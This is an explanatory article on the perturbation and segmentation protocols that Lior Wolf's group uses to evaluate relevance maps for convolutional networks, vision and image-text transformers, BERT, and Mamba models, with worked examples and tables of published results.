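# How Lior Wolf's group tests relevance maps: perturbation and segmentation protocols

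## The two tests and their first uses, up to 2020

Lior Wolf is a professor of computer science at Tel Aviv University who also leads humanoid robotics at Mobileye and previously worked at Facebook AI Research, according to Mobileye's *Prof. Lior Wolf*. Since 2019, Wolf and a changing group of students and co-authors have published methods for identifying which parts of an input a neural network relied on. They have judged these methods mainly by two tests. One erases parts of the input, and the other compares the parts a method marks with an object that people have outlined.

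A procedure of this kind is called an attribution method, and its output is a relevance map. For a photograph, the map gives each pixel a score representing how much it contributed to the network's output, such as the label "dog". Researchers often call the map a heatmap because they usually draw it as a colour overlay. Maps from different attribution methods differ considerably. For the same network and the same photograph of a dog, one method may mark the whole animal and another little more than its edges. Nobody knows the true contributions, so researchers cannot check the maps against them.

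Researchers test relevance maps for one of two properties. Faithfulness is how well a map reflects what the network actually used, whether or not the map looks right to people. Localization is how well the map coincides with the object. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) write that a heatmap "is not a segmentation mask", and they illustrate the difference with a handwritten 3. A map that covers all the ink has perfect localization, but most of that ink would also be there in an 8. The 3 is distinguished by the missing stroke on the left, so a faithful map should mark some blank paper.

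### Erasing pixels in order

The erasing test for colour images comes from a paper by Samek and colleagues, published in a journal in 2017. The test starts with a relevance map for the label that the network chose. The experimenter divides the image into small regions, sorts them from most to least relevant, and overwrites the top region with uninformative pixels. The network then scores the damaged image. The experimenter overwrites the second region as well, runs the network again, and continues down the list. If the map is faithful, the score should fall fast. Samek and colleagues call this order "most relevant first", and Wolf's group calls it positive perturbation.

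They sum up the fall as the area over the perturbation curve:

$$\mathrm{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)})-f(x^{(k)})\right\rangle$$

Here $x^{(0)}$ is the intact image, $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ regions are removed, $L$ is the number of removals, and $f$ is the network's score for the class. The angle brackets denote the average over all test images. Each term is the total drop in score so far, so an early drop counts again at every later step, and a good ordering gives a large AOPC.

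The same list also works backwards. With the least relevant regions first (negative perturbation), a good map should leave the score almost untouched for a long time. An appendix to the paper subtracts one curve from the other to get the area between them:

$$\mathrm{ABPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(k)}_{\text{least first}})-f(x^{(k)}_{\text{most first}})\right\rangle$$

Many later papers report the area under the curve (AUC) instead of the area over it. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (2016) did so within a year, and *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) still defines the test that way. This change doesn't affect which map ranks best. The intact image has the same score whichever map is tested, so for the same images and steps, the map with the largest AOPC also has the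 smallest AUC. Wolf's group makes a second, more important change by tracking accuracy, the share of images that the network still labels correctly, instead of the class score that Samek and colleagues track. Accuracy is a coarser measure because an image counts as fully correct until another label overtakes the right one.

The experimenter also has to choose what to paint over the erased regions. Samek and colleagues compared four fills on a collection of scene photographs: uniformly random colours, random colours that match the statistics of real images, the average colour at that position, and a blur. The network still recognised scenes after their most relevant regions were blurred, and filling those regions with the average colour did not work much better. Both random fills opened a much wider gap between the two curves. Samek and colleagues also wanted the fill to keep the damaged image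 close to the images the network was trained on. This is hard to do, and the difficulty later became the main objection to the test.

For their main comparison, they took 5,040 images from each of three collections and overwrote 100 regions of 9 by 9 pixels, 15.7% of each image, with random colours. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the layers to the input while keeping its total constant, beat two older methods on all three collections. One of the older methods, which scores pixels by the size of the network's gradient, did worse than a random order on one collection. All five authors had also co-written the 2015 paper that introduced LRP, so they had a stake in the result. Their reply, that the test uses only the ranking of the pixels and does not depend on LRP's rule of keeping the total constant, seems right but incomplete.

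### A removal example

The following numbers are invented. A network labels images correctly at these rates after an experimenter has erased part of each one:

| Share of pixels removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, most relevant first | 60 | 30 | 15 | 8 | 4 |
| Accuracy, least relevant first | 78 | 74 | 65 | 48 | 20 |

The area under a curve is the total area of the strips beneath the straight lines that join its points. Each strip is 0.2 wide and as high as the average of its two ends. In positive perturbation the first strip is 0.2 × (60 + 30)/2 = 9.0, and the others are 4.5, 2.3 and 1.2, for a total of 17.0. In negative perturbation the strips are 15.2, 13.9, 11.3 and 6.8, for a total of 47.2. A network that never made a mistake would reach 80 rather than 100, because the curve runs only from 10% to 90%.

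An area of 17.0 is hard to interpret on its own, because a fragile network would give a low figure for any map. The gap between the two areas is more useful, because a map that orders the pixels at random has an expected gap of zero on any network and with any fill. The reverse of a random order is another, equally likely random order, so at every step the set of missing pixels has the same distribution whichever end the experimenter starts from. The expected accuracy at each step is then the same in both directions, and so is the expected area. The gap in the example is 47.2 − 17.0 = 30.2, and apart from sampling noise, all of it comes from information in the ordering.

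That information need not be about the network, though. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so a map that ranked pixels by their distance from the centre would show a positive gap on such pictures, even though it was made without the network. The size of a gap also depends on the network and the fill, as Samek and colleagues say of their ABPC, so gaps from different papers should not be ranked against each other.

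The area under a curve also doesn't show the curve's shape. The review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) ran the most-relevant-first test on three methods. With Integrated Gradients, which averages the network's gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, the score fell by far the fastest at first, but then the fall stalled. Whether this is better than a slower, steadier fall depends on whether the user cares about the top few pixels or the whole ranking.

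### Comparing the map with an outline

The localization test needs no erasing. It needs photographs in which somebody has marked the pixels of the object, and a rule for turning a relevance map into a yes or no for each pixel. Here is another invented example, an image of eight pixels whose object fills the first three:

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
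| Relevance | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| On the object | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| Above the mean | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | no |

The relevance values add up to 2.4, so the mean is 0.3, and a threshold at the mean selects pixels 1, 2 and 4. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels on which the last two rows agree, which here is six of eight, or 75%.

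Intersection over union (IoU) is stricter than pixel accuracy. It divides the number of pixels that both rows assign to the object by the number that at least one row assigns to it. Here that is two out of four, or 50%. The same calculation for the background gives four out of six, or 66.7%, and the mean of the two, the mIoU, is 58.3%. Guillaumin, Küttel and Ferrari (2014), in *ImageNet Auto-annotation with Segmentation Propagation*, explain why IoU is the better guide for small objects and show a segmentation with 95% pixel accuracy and an IoU of only 21%. If an object fills 5% of the picture, a map that marks nothing at all still gets 95% pixel accuracy, but its IoU for the object is zero. Averaging this with the background's IoU of 95% gives an mIoU of 47.5%.

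The third measure, mean average precision (mAP), needs no threshold. It ranks the pixels from most to least relevant and, at each object pixel, computes the share of pixels so far that lie on the object. The average of those shares is the average precision, which reaches 100% only when every object pixel outranks every background pixel. In the example, pixels 1 and 2 each contribute 100%. Pixel 3 ties with two background pixels at 0.1, and three of the six pixels with relevance of at least 0.1 lie on the object, so it contributes 50%. The average precision is therefore 83.3%, and the mAP is the mean of such figures over many images. This map scores higher here than on mIoU because the cut at the mean makes its ranking look worse than it is.

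The outlines in Wolf's papers mostly come from ImageNet-Segmentation, a by-product of work by Guillaumin and colleagues. They had built a program to segment half a million ImageNet photographs automatically and needed human outlines to check it, so they did not choose the images with explanation in mind. They paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to outline the object in ten random images from each of 446 classes, 4,460 images in all, with several annotators per image. They then cleaned the results by hand and discarded 184 images that had no good outline, leaving 4,276 images in 445 classes. The classes all come from ImageNet's animal and instrument branches because those were the two on which they ran the program.

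### Relative Attributing Propagation

The first of Wolf's papers to use both tests was *Relative Attributing Propagation* (Nam, Gur and colleagues, 2019), a collaboration with Korea University that appeared at the AAAI conference in 2020. The paper addresses a problem with LRP, which in its usual form follows evidence for and against the label separately. On a picture of a dog, both kinds of evidence concentrate on the dog and largely cancel when added together, leaving a speckle of adjacent positive and negative pixels. The new method, RAP, ranks neurons by how much they contributed in either direction. It then subtracts an equal amount from every active neuron at each layer, so that the least influential ones end up below zero while the total stays constant.

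Negative relevance therefore changes its meaning. In LRP it marks evidence against the label, and in RAP it marks what hardly mattered.

For the erasing test, Nam and colleagues used 10,000 ImageNet images that the network had classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. They ran only negative perturbation on two standard image networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, setting the 100 least relevant remaining pixels to zero at each step, up to 4,000 pixels. Accuracy hardly changed with RAP but fell quickly with the other methods that give negative scores.

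There are two reasons not to make too much of this. First, the test checks only the very bottom of each ranking. The usual input image for these networks is 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 in total, so 4,000 is about 8%. Second, a low rank means different things in the two methods, which favours RAP. LRP's lowest-ranked pixels are its strongest evidence against the label and often lie on the object, so erasing them first damages the dog. RAP's are mostly background by construction. The curves show that RAP finds pixels the network can spare, but not that LRP was wrong about which pixels counted against the label. Nam and colleagues point out that erasing pixels that count against the label doesn't always raise accuracy. Even at this early stage of the group's work, they acknowledge that some loss of accuracy is inevitable, since distorting colour and shape can itself upset the classification.

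The localization results are more extensive. One measure, which Nam and colleagues adapted from earlier work, is the outside-inside ratio. It uses only a rectangular box around the object:

$$\mu=\frac{\bar R^{+}_{\text{out}}+\bar R^{-}_{\text{in}}}{\bar R^{+}_{\text{in}}+\bar R^{-}_{\text{out}}}$$

The bars denote the average per pixel, and negative relevance is counted by its absolute value. The ratio divides misplaced relevance (positive outside the box, negative inside it) by well-placed relevance, so lower is better. On VGG-16, RAP scored 0.252, compared with 0.616 for the LRP variant that keeps both signs. Integrated Gradients scored 1.230, so more of its relevance was misplaced than well placed.

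On ImageNet-Segmentation, RAP reached 79.23% pixel accuracy and 62.23% mIoU with VGG-16. The runner-up, Pattern Attribution, reached 76.84% and 58.05%. Nam and colleagues also compared RAP's mIoU with those of other researchers' models trained specifically to find objects, which ranged from 57.30% to 64.22%. RAP's result is striking for a method that nobody trained to segment, provided that both sides treated the background the same way. In the eight-pixel example, leaving the background out lowers the score from 58.3% to 50%.

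Guillaumin and colleagues had tried GrabCut, a standard segmentation algorithm, with no hint except a window in the centre of the image, and it labelled 73.4% of pixels correctly. Five of the seven methods that RAP beat had lower pixel accuracy. The two papers may have prepared the images differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a good part of any score in the seventies comes from photographers' tendency to centre their subjects.

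### Attribution Guided Factorization

RAP is not class-specific, a limitation that neither test could reveal in the form that Nam and colleagues used. For a picture of a dog and a cat, its maps for "dog" and "cat" are nearly the same. LRP has the same limitation. In *Visualization of Supervised and Self-Supervised Neural Networks via Attribution Guided Factorization* (2021, posted in 2020), Gur, Ali and Wolf attribute this to what they call saliency bias, in which strongly active features attract relevance whatever class the map is for. Their method, AGF, sends relevance and gradients back through the network together. At each layer it uses the relevance to split the features into foreground and background, and it adjusts the result so that the total stays constant.

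They changed the erasing test to match. It now covered all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set, whether or not the network, VGG-19, classified them correctly, and it erased much larger shares of each image. They ran it first with maps for the predicted class and then with maps for the target class, which is the true label. A class-specific method should do better in the second run. If the network has mislabelled a cat as a dog, a map for "cat" protects the cat's pixels, and erasing the rest may lead the network to the right answer. A method that ignores the class produces the same map in both runs, so its score should not improve. The table gives the results for six of the methods and their localization scores on ImageNet-Segmentation; higher is better in every column.

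| Method | Negative AUC, predicted class | Negative AUC, target class | Pixel accuracy (%) | mAP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 10.4 | 10.5 | 72.7 | 67.4 |
| LRP | 26.8 | 26.8 | 74.9 | 69.9 |
| FullGrad | 32.1 | 32.4 | 75.8 | 70.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 37.8 | 39.4 | 66.5 | 62.4 |
| RAP | 38.7 | 38.7 | 78.8 | 73.7 |
| AGF | 38.9 | 40.0 | 79.9 | 76.7 |

AGF scores highest throughout, but it leads RAP by only 0.2 for the predicted class. The stronger evidence for AGF is in the second column, which uses the true label. There AGF rises by 1.1 to 40.0, while RAP stays at 38.7. Grad-CAM, an older class-specific method that weights the features of one deep layer by their gradients, comes closest to AGF in that column and gains more from the true label (1.6).

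The erasing and localization tests also rank the methods differently. At keeping accuracy up, Grad-CAM is third of the six for the predicted class and second for the target class, but it is last on both localization measures. Integrated Gradients is far behind the other methods in the erasing test, but it gets more pixels right than Grad-CAM. The texture of the maps may partly explain this. Grad-CAM's maps are coarse blobs, so erasing the lowest-ranked pixels first leaves a solid patch of the picture intact, whereas a map of scattered dots leaves the object in fragments. An extra experiment by Gur and colleagues is consistent with this explanation. When they took Grad-CAM from a layer four steps closer to the input, where its maps are finer, the AUC for the predicted class fell from 37.8 to 29.9. Four layers further down, it was 16.0. Shallower layers also carry less information about the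 class, so the experiment can't separate the two causes, but a high negative AUC may reflect more than faithfulness.

Gur and colleagues write that explanation methods tackle two different questions: which pixels affect the classification most, and which pixels the network identifies as belonging to the predicted class. They say that AGF answers the second. The distinction affects which test is suitable. A network may need only a dog's eyes and muzzle to classify it, and a map that marks only those should do very well when the most relevant pixels are removed first. A map that covers the whole dog evenly may do worse, because some of the first pixels removed come from the flank and the tail. It avoids this problem in negative perturbation, where the least relevant pixels are removed first, because the background goes before any part of the animal. Negative perturbation therefore suits the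 question that AGF answers, and it is the only order that Gur and colleagues ran, as it had been for RAP. Neither paper measured how fast accuracy falls when the top-ranked pixels are removed first, which Wolf's group began to measure in its transformer papers of 2021.

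## The 2021 protocol for vision and image-text transformers

Wolf's group began erasing pixels in both orders when it turned from convolutional networks such as VGG, which slide small filters across an image, to transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens and updates them together through a stack of blocks. In text, a token is a word or part of one. In the vision transformer ViT-Base, it is a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, so a 224 by 224 image becomes a grid of 14 by 14 patches. In each block, every token takes in information from the others, weighted by an attention matrix. Row 5, for instance, holds the weights that token 5 puts on each token, and every row adds up to one. A block has several such matrices in parallel, one for each attention head. An extra classification token, which corresponds to no patch, gathers information from the rest, and the network predicts the label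 from it alone.

Attention rollout builds a relevance map from a transformer's attention weights. It averages the heads in each block, adds the identity matrix (because each token also carries its own content forward unchanged), and multiplies the results across blocks. The classification token's row then has a score for every patch. The attention weights cover only part of what a block computes, and they don't depend on which class the user asks about, so rollout gives an image the same map for "dog" and "cat".

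Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, keep the multiplication and replace the weights. Their method, Transformer Attribution, computes

$$\bar A^{(b)}=I+\mathbb{E}_h\left[\left(\nabla A^{(b)}\odot R^{(b)}\right)^{+}\right],\qquad C=\bar A^{(1)}\cdot\bar A^{(2)}\cdots\bar A^{(B)}$$

Here $A^{(b)}$ denotes the attention matrices of block $b$, $\nabla A^{(b)}$ the gradient of the class score with respect to them, and $R^{(b)}$ the relevance that LRP assigns to them. The operator $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, the plus sign sets negative products to zero, and $\mathbb{E}_h$ averages over heads. The relevance map is the classification token's row of $C$, arranged as a 14 by 14 grid and smoothly enlarged to the size of the image. The map changes with the chosen class because both the gradient and the relevance are computed for that class.

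Chefer and colleagues had to fix two problems in LRP before using it to compute $R^{(b)}$. When a block adds two inputs, LRP splits the relevance in proportion to their values. If the inputs are 1,000 and −999, which sum to 1, one unit of relevance becomes 1,000 units for the first input and −999 for the second. These shares add up to the correct total but are useless as individual scores. When a block multiplies two matrices, LRP assigns the full relevance to each, which doubles the total. Chefer and colleagues rescale the shares after both operations so that the total stays constant and neither input receives more than that total.

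### The erasing test on ViT-Base

Chefer and colleagues decline to define what a map should show. They note that it could cover every pixel of the object or only the sparse locations that led the model to choose the label, and they say their approach "avoids controversial issues". Their stated goal is better performance on "the acceptable benchmarks of the field". This leaves no principle for choosing between two tests when their results conflict.

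For the erasing test, Wolf's group computes a relevance map for each of the 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set. They then mask the pixels in order of relevance, once from most to least relevant and once from least to most, and record the mean top-1 accuracy as more pixels are erased. For each order, they take the area under the accuracy curve between 10% and 90% of pixels erased.

The paper doesn't state what value the masked pixels take, although Samek and colleagues had found that this choice changes the curves considerably. It also doesn't state whether the area is a plain sum or an average over the interval. Because the interval is 0.8 wide, an area of 54.16 means an average accuracy of 67.7% if it is a sum and 54.16% if it is an average. These omissions don't make comparisons within the paper unfair, provided that every method had the same treatment, but they make it risky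 to compare the scores with those in other papers.

Chefer and colleagues run the test once with maps for the predicted class and once with maps for the target class, as Gur and colleagues had done for AGF to identify methods whose maps don't depend on the class. The two classes are the same when the network labels an image correctly, so any difference between the runs comes from images it mislabels. In positive perturbation, using a map for the wrong label can even raise accuracy, because erasing the pixels behind the mistake may make the network predict the true label. The target run also uses the true label, which nobody has for a new photograph. It is better read as a check on whether a method is class-specific than as a second measure of quality.

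The table gives their 2021 results for the predicted class, including the difference between the two areas, and the localization scores on ImageNet-Segmentation. Researchers have since tested newer methods the same way.

| Method | Negative AUC | Positive AUC | Gap | Pixel accuracy (%) | mAP (%) | mIoU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer Attribution | 54.16 | 17.03 | 37.1 | 79.70 | 86.03 | 61.95 |
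| Rollout | 53.1 | 20.05 | 33.1 | 73.54 | 84.76 | 55.42 |
| Partial LRP | 50.49 | 19.64 | 30.9 | 76.31 | 84.67 | 57.94 |
| Raw attention | 45.55 | 23.99 | 21.6 | 67.84 | 80.24 | 46.37 |
| Grad-CAM | 41.52 | 34.06 | 7.5 | 64.44 | 71.60 | 40.82 |
| LRP | 43.49 | 41.94 | 1.6 | 51.09 | 55.68 | 32.89 |

A random order has an expected gap of zero, so LRP's gap of 1.6 means that its ranking carries almost no information about which parts of the image ViT relies on. Its localization scores are also close to chance. Tossing a coin for each pixel would give 50% pixel accuracy and an mIoU of a little under a third, and LRP gets 51.09% and 32.89%. The same basic method had done well on convolutional networks. Partial LRP, which stops at the attention matrices of the last block and uses their relevance as the map, has a gap of 30.9. The problem must therefore arise when LRP propagates relevance down through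 the earlier blocks, which fits Chefer and colleagues' diagnosis of unstable sums.

Grad-CAM's low score of 7.5 is for an adaptation of the method, so it is weaker evidence about Grad-CAM itself. Grad-CAM was designed for the last convolutional layer, and ViT has no equivalent, because only the classification token feeds the label and the gradient at every other final token is zero. Chefer and colleagues applied it to the last attention layer instead, which they describe as the best way they found.

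Rollout's result is the most awkward for the new method, because rollout achieves 89% of Transformer Attribution's gap without using gradients or class information. Most ImageNet photographs show one main object, so a map of whatever the network attends to is usually close to a map for the label. Some of rollout's 33 points may also come from photographers' habit of centring their subjects, but Chefer and colleagues didn't test a map based only on distance from the centre, so we don't know how many.

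Chefer and colleagues also tested reduced versions of their own method. Replacing the gradients of the attention weights with the weights themselves shrinks the gap to 34.7. Using only the last block, without multiplying across blocks, gives 34.4, which is still better than rollout over the whole network. Using only a block near the input gives 10.1. They conclude that most of the advantage comes from combining relevance with gradients, and the last-block result supports this. The texture of the maps may have affected the earlier comparison of Grad-CAM with other methods, but it is less of a concern here because every method except full LRP starts from the same coarse grid of patches.

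In the run for the target class, Transformer Attribution improves to 55.04 and 16.04, and Grad-CAM to 42.02 and 33.56. Partial LRP's scores don't change, and one of LRP's two scores changes by 0.01. Chefer and colleagues left out rollout and raw attention, whose maps cannot change with the class. The improvements are about one point or less, understandably, since only misclassified images can contribute, but they distinguish the class-specific methods from the rest.

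On localization, Transformer Attribution leads rollout by more than six points in pixel accuracy and mIoU but by only 1.3 in mAP. Only mAP needs no threshold, so it seems that the two methods rank pixels about equally well and that much of the larger lead comes from thresholding each map at its mean. Chefer and colleagues describe segmentation as a general case of the "pointing game", which checks whether a map's highest point lies on the object. They cite a 2019 benchmark paper by Hooker and colleagues for this, though that paper is better known for its criticism of tests that erase parts of the input.

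### Film reviews

For the third test, Chefer and colleagues trained BERT-base, a language transformer that accepts up to 512 tokens, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The reviews come from ERASER, a set of text benchmarks in which people have marked the passages that justify each label. They used 1,600 reviews for training and 200 for testing. For each test review, they took the 10 tokens with the highest relevance, then the top 20, and so on up to 80, and compared each set with the marked passages.

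Their measure is token-F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of selected tokens that people had marked) and recall (the share of marked tokens that the method selected). Every method's score rises as the selection grows, and Transformer Attribution scores highest at every size, though all the scores are well under 0.3. They are low partly because a small selection can include only a few of the marked tokens. If people marked 150 tokens in a review and a method selects 10, all of them within the marked passages, precision is 100% but recall is only 6.7%, which gives an F1 of 0.125.

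The test measures what Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, call plausibility, meaning how convincing an explanation is to people, as distinct from faithfulness. The annotators marked their passages without reference to BERT, and the experimenter does not erase words from the input or run BERT again. If the network relied on some quirk of punctuation, a faithful map would mark the punctuation and lose points for it.

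An appendix by Chefer and colleagues illustrates the difference. Partial LRP marks words with both positive and negative connotations, whichever class it is meant to explain. This helps its score because the annotators marked whole sentences, which often contain both. Chefer and colleagues also note that BERT splits "joyless" into "joy" and "less", which support opposite classes. A map for "negative" that leaves out "joy" may describe the network correctly, but it misses a token that a human annotator would have marked.

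### Questions about pictures

The second paper of 2021 extends the protocol to networks that take an image and a text together. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, also simplify the method. They drop LRP and put the attention matrix itself where its relevance used to be:

$$\bar A=\mathbb{E}_h\left[\left(\nabla A\odot A\right)^{+}\right],\qquad R\leftarrow R+\bar A\cdot R$$

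The method keeps four running tables $R$: text to text, image to image, and one for each direction between them. The first two start as identity matrices, because each token initially contains only itself, and the other two start at zero. Each attention layer then adds its contribution. Some networks have co-attention layers, in which the tokens of one modality draw on those of the other. The update for these layers also accounts for how much each modality's tokens have already mixed with one another. Transformer Attribution has no rule for co-attention, so Chefer and colleagues applied it only to the last co-attention layer for the comparison.

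Chefer and colleagues tested two networks on visual question answering, which pairs a photograph with a question such as "is the tub white?". LXMERT uses co-attention, while VisualBERT puts the image and text tokens in one sequence and uses only self-attention. For 10,000 random questions from the validation set, they computed the relevance maps and then removed the tokens of one modality step by step, from none to all, while leaving the other intact. Each table cell gives the negative AUC followed by the positive AUC, as published in 2021.

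| Method | LXMERT, image | LXMERT, text | VisualBERT, image | VisualBERT, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 63.24 / 51.10 | 48.70 / 21.61 | 68.40 / 49.90 | 52.79 / 31.66 |
| Transformer Attribution | 61.46 / 52.75 | 48.24 / 21.68 | 68.19 / 49.39 | 49.68 / 33.91 |
| Partial LRP | 60.90 / 52.82 | 45.15 / 24.22 | 67.42 / 51.22 | 46.51 / 36.85 |
| Raw attention | 61.34 / 54.17 | 38.32 / 32.56 | 67.68 / 50.85 | 46.99 / 36.52 |
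| Grad-CAM | 60.08 / 59.21 | 37.99 / 34.14 | 65.89 / 63 | 44.31 / 41.45 |
| Rollout | 58.64 / 57.23 | 32.05 / 39.29 | 67.44 / 58.41 | 40.93 / 40.77 |

Chefer and colleagues point out that accuracy never reaches zero in any of these tests, because the network can still answer from the remaining modality. LXMERT gets roughly 40% of the questions right even with the whole image removed, since many questions have a likely answer that can be guessed without the picture. All the image scores therefore fall within a narrow range, so a lead of one or two points means more here than it would on ImageNet.

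The new method's clearest success is on LXMERT's images, where co-attention matters most. Its gap there is 12.1, against 8.7 for Transformer Attribution. On LXMERT's text the two methods are nearly tied, which makes sense because the relevant table depends mostly on ordinary attention, where the methods differ only in whether they use LRP. Rollout, second on ViT, has a gap of −7.2 on the same text. The negative gap means that LXMERT depends more on the words rollout ranks lowest than on those it ranks highest, so a random order would have done better.

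On VisualBERT's images, Transformer Attribution does slightly better than the new method on the positive test (49.39 against 49.90, where lower is better) and has a slightly larger gap (18.8 against 18.5). With 10,000 questions, the sampling error of a single accuracy near 50% is about half a point. Running both methods on the same questions reduces the error of the difference, but the two are still practically tied. On VisualBERT's text, the new method has a gap of 21.1 against 15.8, a difference too large to attribute to sampling error.

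An appendix shows that the image test barely distinguishes between variants of the method. In one variant, Chefer and colleagues removed the step that rescales the self-attention tables. In another, they removed the self-attention part of the co-attention update. Both variants did slightly better than the full method on LXMERT's positive image test (50.60 and 50.57, against 51.10) and slightly worse on the negative one. LXMERT receives 36 regions already picked out by an object detector, rather than patches, and Chefer and colleagues explain that the variants usually agree on the top region, which is enough for the answer.

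### Segmenting with a detector

The same changes reduce performance more on DETR, a transformer that finds objects and draws boxes around them. Its developers trained it on boxes and class labels, without outlines. Chefer and colleagues used relevance maps to turn each detection into an outline on COCO's 5,000 validation images. They kept detections with a class probability above 50%, computed a map for each one, and separated object from background with Otsu's method, which picks the threshold that best divides the values into two groups.

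COCO's usual scoring counts an outline as correct if its IoU with the human outline reaches a threshold, and averages the results over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Chefer, Gur and Wolf started at 0.2 instead, which added six easier thresholds, according to the instructions released with their code. They explain that an outline can't be better than the box it came from, that the maps are often not contiguous, and that Otsu's method can leave holes. They also left out separate results for small objects. In a footnote, they add that under a stricter threshold the older methods scored only slightly above chance, and the new one only two to three times above it.

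At the lower threshold, the new method has an average precision of 13.1, against 7.2 for Transformer Attribution, 5.6 for raw attention and 0.1 for rollout. On large objects it scores 24.6, against 12.4 for Transformer Attribution. The lower threshold helps every method, and Chefer and colleagues disclose it, so the ranking is informative. But they chose it knowing how the methods fared under a stricter one, and the scores can't be compared with ordinary COCO results. Transformer Attribution was also built for a different kind of network. The test supports the narrower claim that a method for encoder-decoder networks like DETR needs its own rules for the attention between encoder and decoder. Without the rescaling step, the new method's average precision falls from 13.1 to 11.7. It falls to 0.1 when each layer's result replaces the running table instead of adding to it.

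Finally, Chefer and colleagues tested the simpler method on ViT-Base with the original erasing test. For the predicted class, it scored 54.61 on negative perturbation and 17.32 on positive, against 54.16 and 17.03 for Transformer Attribution, so it was slightly better on negative and slightly worse on positive. The gap between the negative and positive scores was 37.3 for the simpler method and 37.1 for Transformer Attribution. With maps for the target class, the gap was 39.0 for both. Chefer and colleagues conclude that LRP can be dropped, and the scores support this within the limits of these tests. Matching Transformer Attribution was enough to justify the change, because LRP needs custom code for every layer of a network, whereas the simpler method needs only the attention matrices and their gradients.

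## Text classifiers and state-space models, 2022 to 2025

Chefer and colleagues ended 2021 with a method that no longer needed LRP. A year later Wolf's group returned to LRP, this time working with Berlin researchers who had helped to invent it. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, begin with Gradient × Input, one of the simplest attribution methods, which multiplies each input value by the gradient of the output with respect to it. The resulting scores should add up to the network's output, but in a transformer they don't. Layer normalization, a step that rescales a layer's values to a standard spread, is one of the causes. If the values $x_i$ enter this step and $y_i$ leave it, their relevance obeys

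$$\sum_i R(x_i)=\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\varepsilon+\mathrm{Var}[x]}\right)\sum_i R(y_i)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001, the bracket is about 0.001, so nearly all the relevance disappears. This happens because doubling every input leaves the normalized values almost unchanged, and the gradient in that direction is therefore close to zero. Ali and colleagues treat the rescaling factor as a constant while they compute the gradient, and they do the same with the attention weights, which also upset the total. What remains is a form of LRP that takes a few extra calls in the network's code.

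### Adding and removing words

The group compares methods on two tasks. The activation task starts with every token in the text replaced by an unknown-word marker. The original tokens are then restored from most to least relevant, and the score is the area under the curve of the probability that the network gives to the true class, so higher is better. The pruning task starts with the full text and replaces tokens with the marker, beginning with those whose relevance is smallest in absolute value. Its score is the area under the curve of the squared change in the network's raw output, so lower is better.

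Activation is negative perturbation run backwards, although it starts with the most relevant tokens, as positive perturbation does. Restoring the 20 most relevant words of a 100-word review gives the network the same input as removing the 80 least relevant. Pruning is negative perturbation run forwards, except that it removes words that count strongly against the label as late as words that count strongly for it. Unlike positive perturbation, neither task removes the most relevant words from an otherwise intact text.

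Probability can change when accuracy does not, as when the true class falls from 0.95 to 0.55. But a score based on probability also depends on how confident the network is, and with two classes it has a high floor, because a network with no useful evidence may still give the true class a probability of about 0.5. The table shows results for two sets of film reviews, IMDB and the shorter SST-2. The 2021 method is the simplified one without LRP, not Transformer Attribution.

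| Method | IMDB, activation | IMDB, pruning | SST-2, activation | SST-2, pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.673 | 2.16 | 0.664 | 3.97 |
| Rollout | 0.738 | 1.04 | 0.713 | 2.43 |
| The group's 2021 method | 0.872 | 1.63 | 0.821 | 2.26 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.920 | 0.87 | 0.847 | 2.10 |
| New LRP method | 0.939 | 0.65 | 0.908 | 1.56 |

The new method scores best on both tasks for all nine datasets in the paper, seven of text and two of graphs. On the film reviews, even unmodified Gradient × Input beats the 2021 method, and most of the further improvement comes from the rule for layer normalization. On the activation task for IMDB, the score is 0.935 with that rule alone and 0.911 with only the attention rule, which is slightly lower than with neither rule.

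On IMDB, rollout does much worse than the 2021 method at activation but better at pruning. Neither method gives negative scores, so ranking words by absolute relevance doesn't change their order, and at any given share of words removed, the network receives the same remaining words in both tasks. The disagreement must therefore come mainly from how the tasks score the network's output, plausibly because the 2021 method keeps words that favour the label. A review cut down to its most enthusiastic words may push the output above its original level, which improves the activation score but worsens the pruning score.

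In a separate experiment on gender bias, Ali and colleagues avoid made-up test sentences because they may fall outside the training distribution and make predictions unstable. A review that consists mostly of unknown-word markers could have the same problem.

### Mamba's hidden attention matrix

Mamba, a state-space model, reads tokens in order and carries a running state instead of computing attention between all tokens. It therefore seems to have no attention matrix for rollout or Transformer Attribution to use. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, derive one. For one channel of the input, a state-space layer computes

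$$h_t=\bar A_t h_{t-1}+\bar B_t x_t,\qquad y_t=C_t h_t$$

where $x_t$ is the input at token $t$, $h_t$ the state and $y_t$ the output. Substituting each state into the next shows that every output is a weighted sum of the inputs so far, with token $j$ contributing to output $i$ with weight

$$\hat\alpha_{ij}=C_i\,\bar A_i\,\bar A_{i-1}\cdots\bar A_{j+1}\,\bar B_j$$

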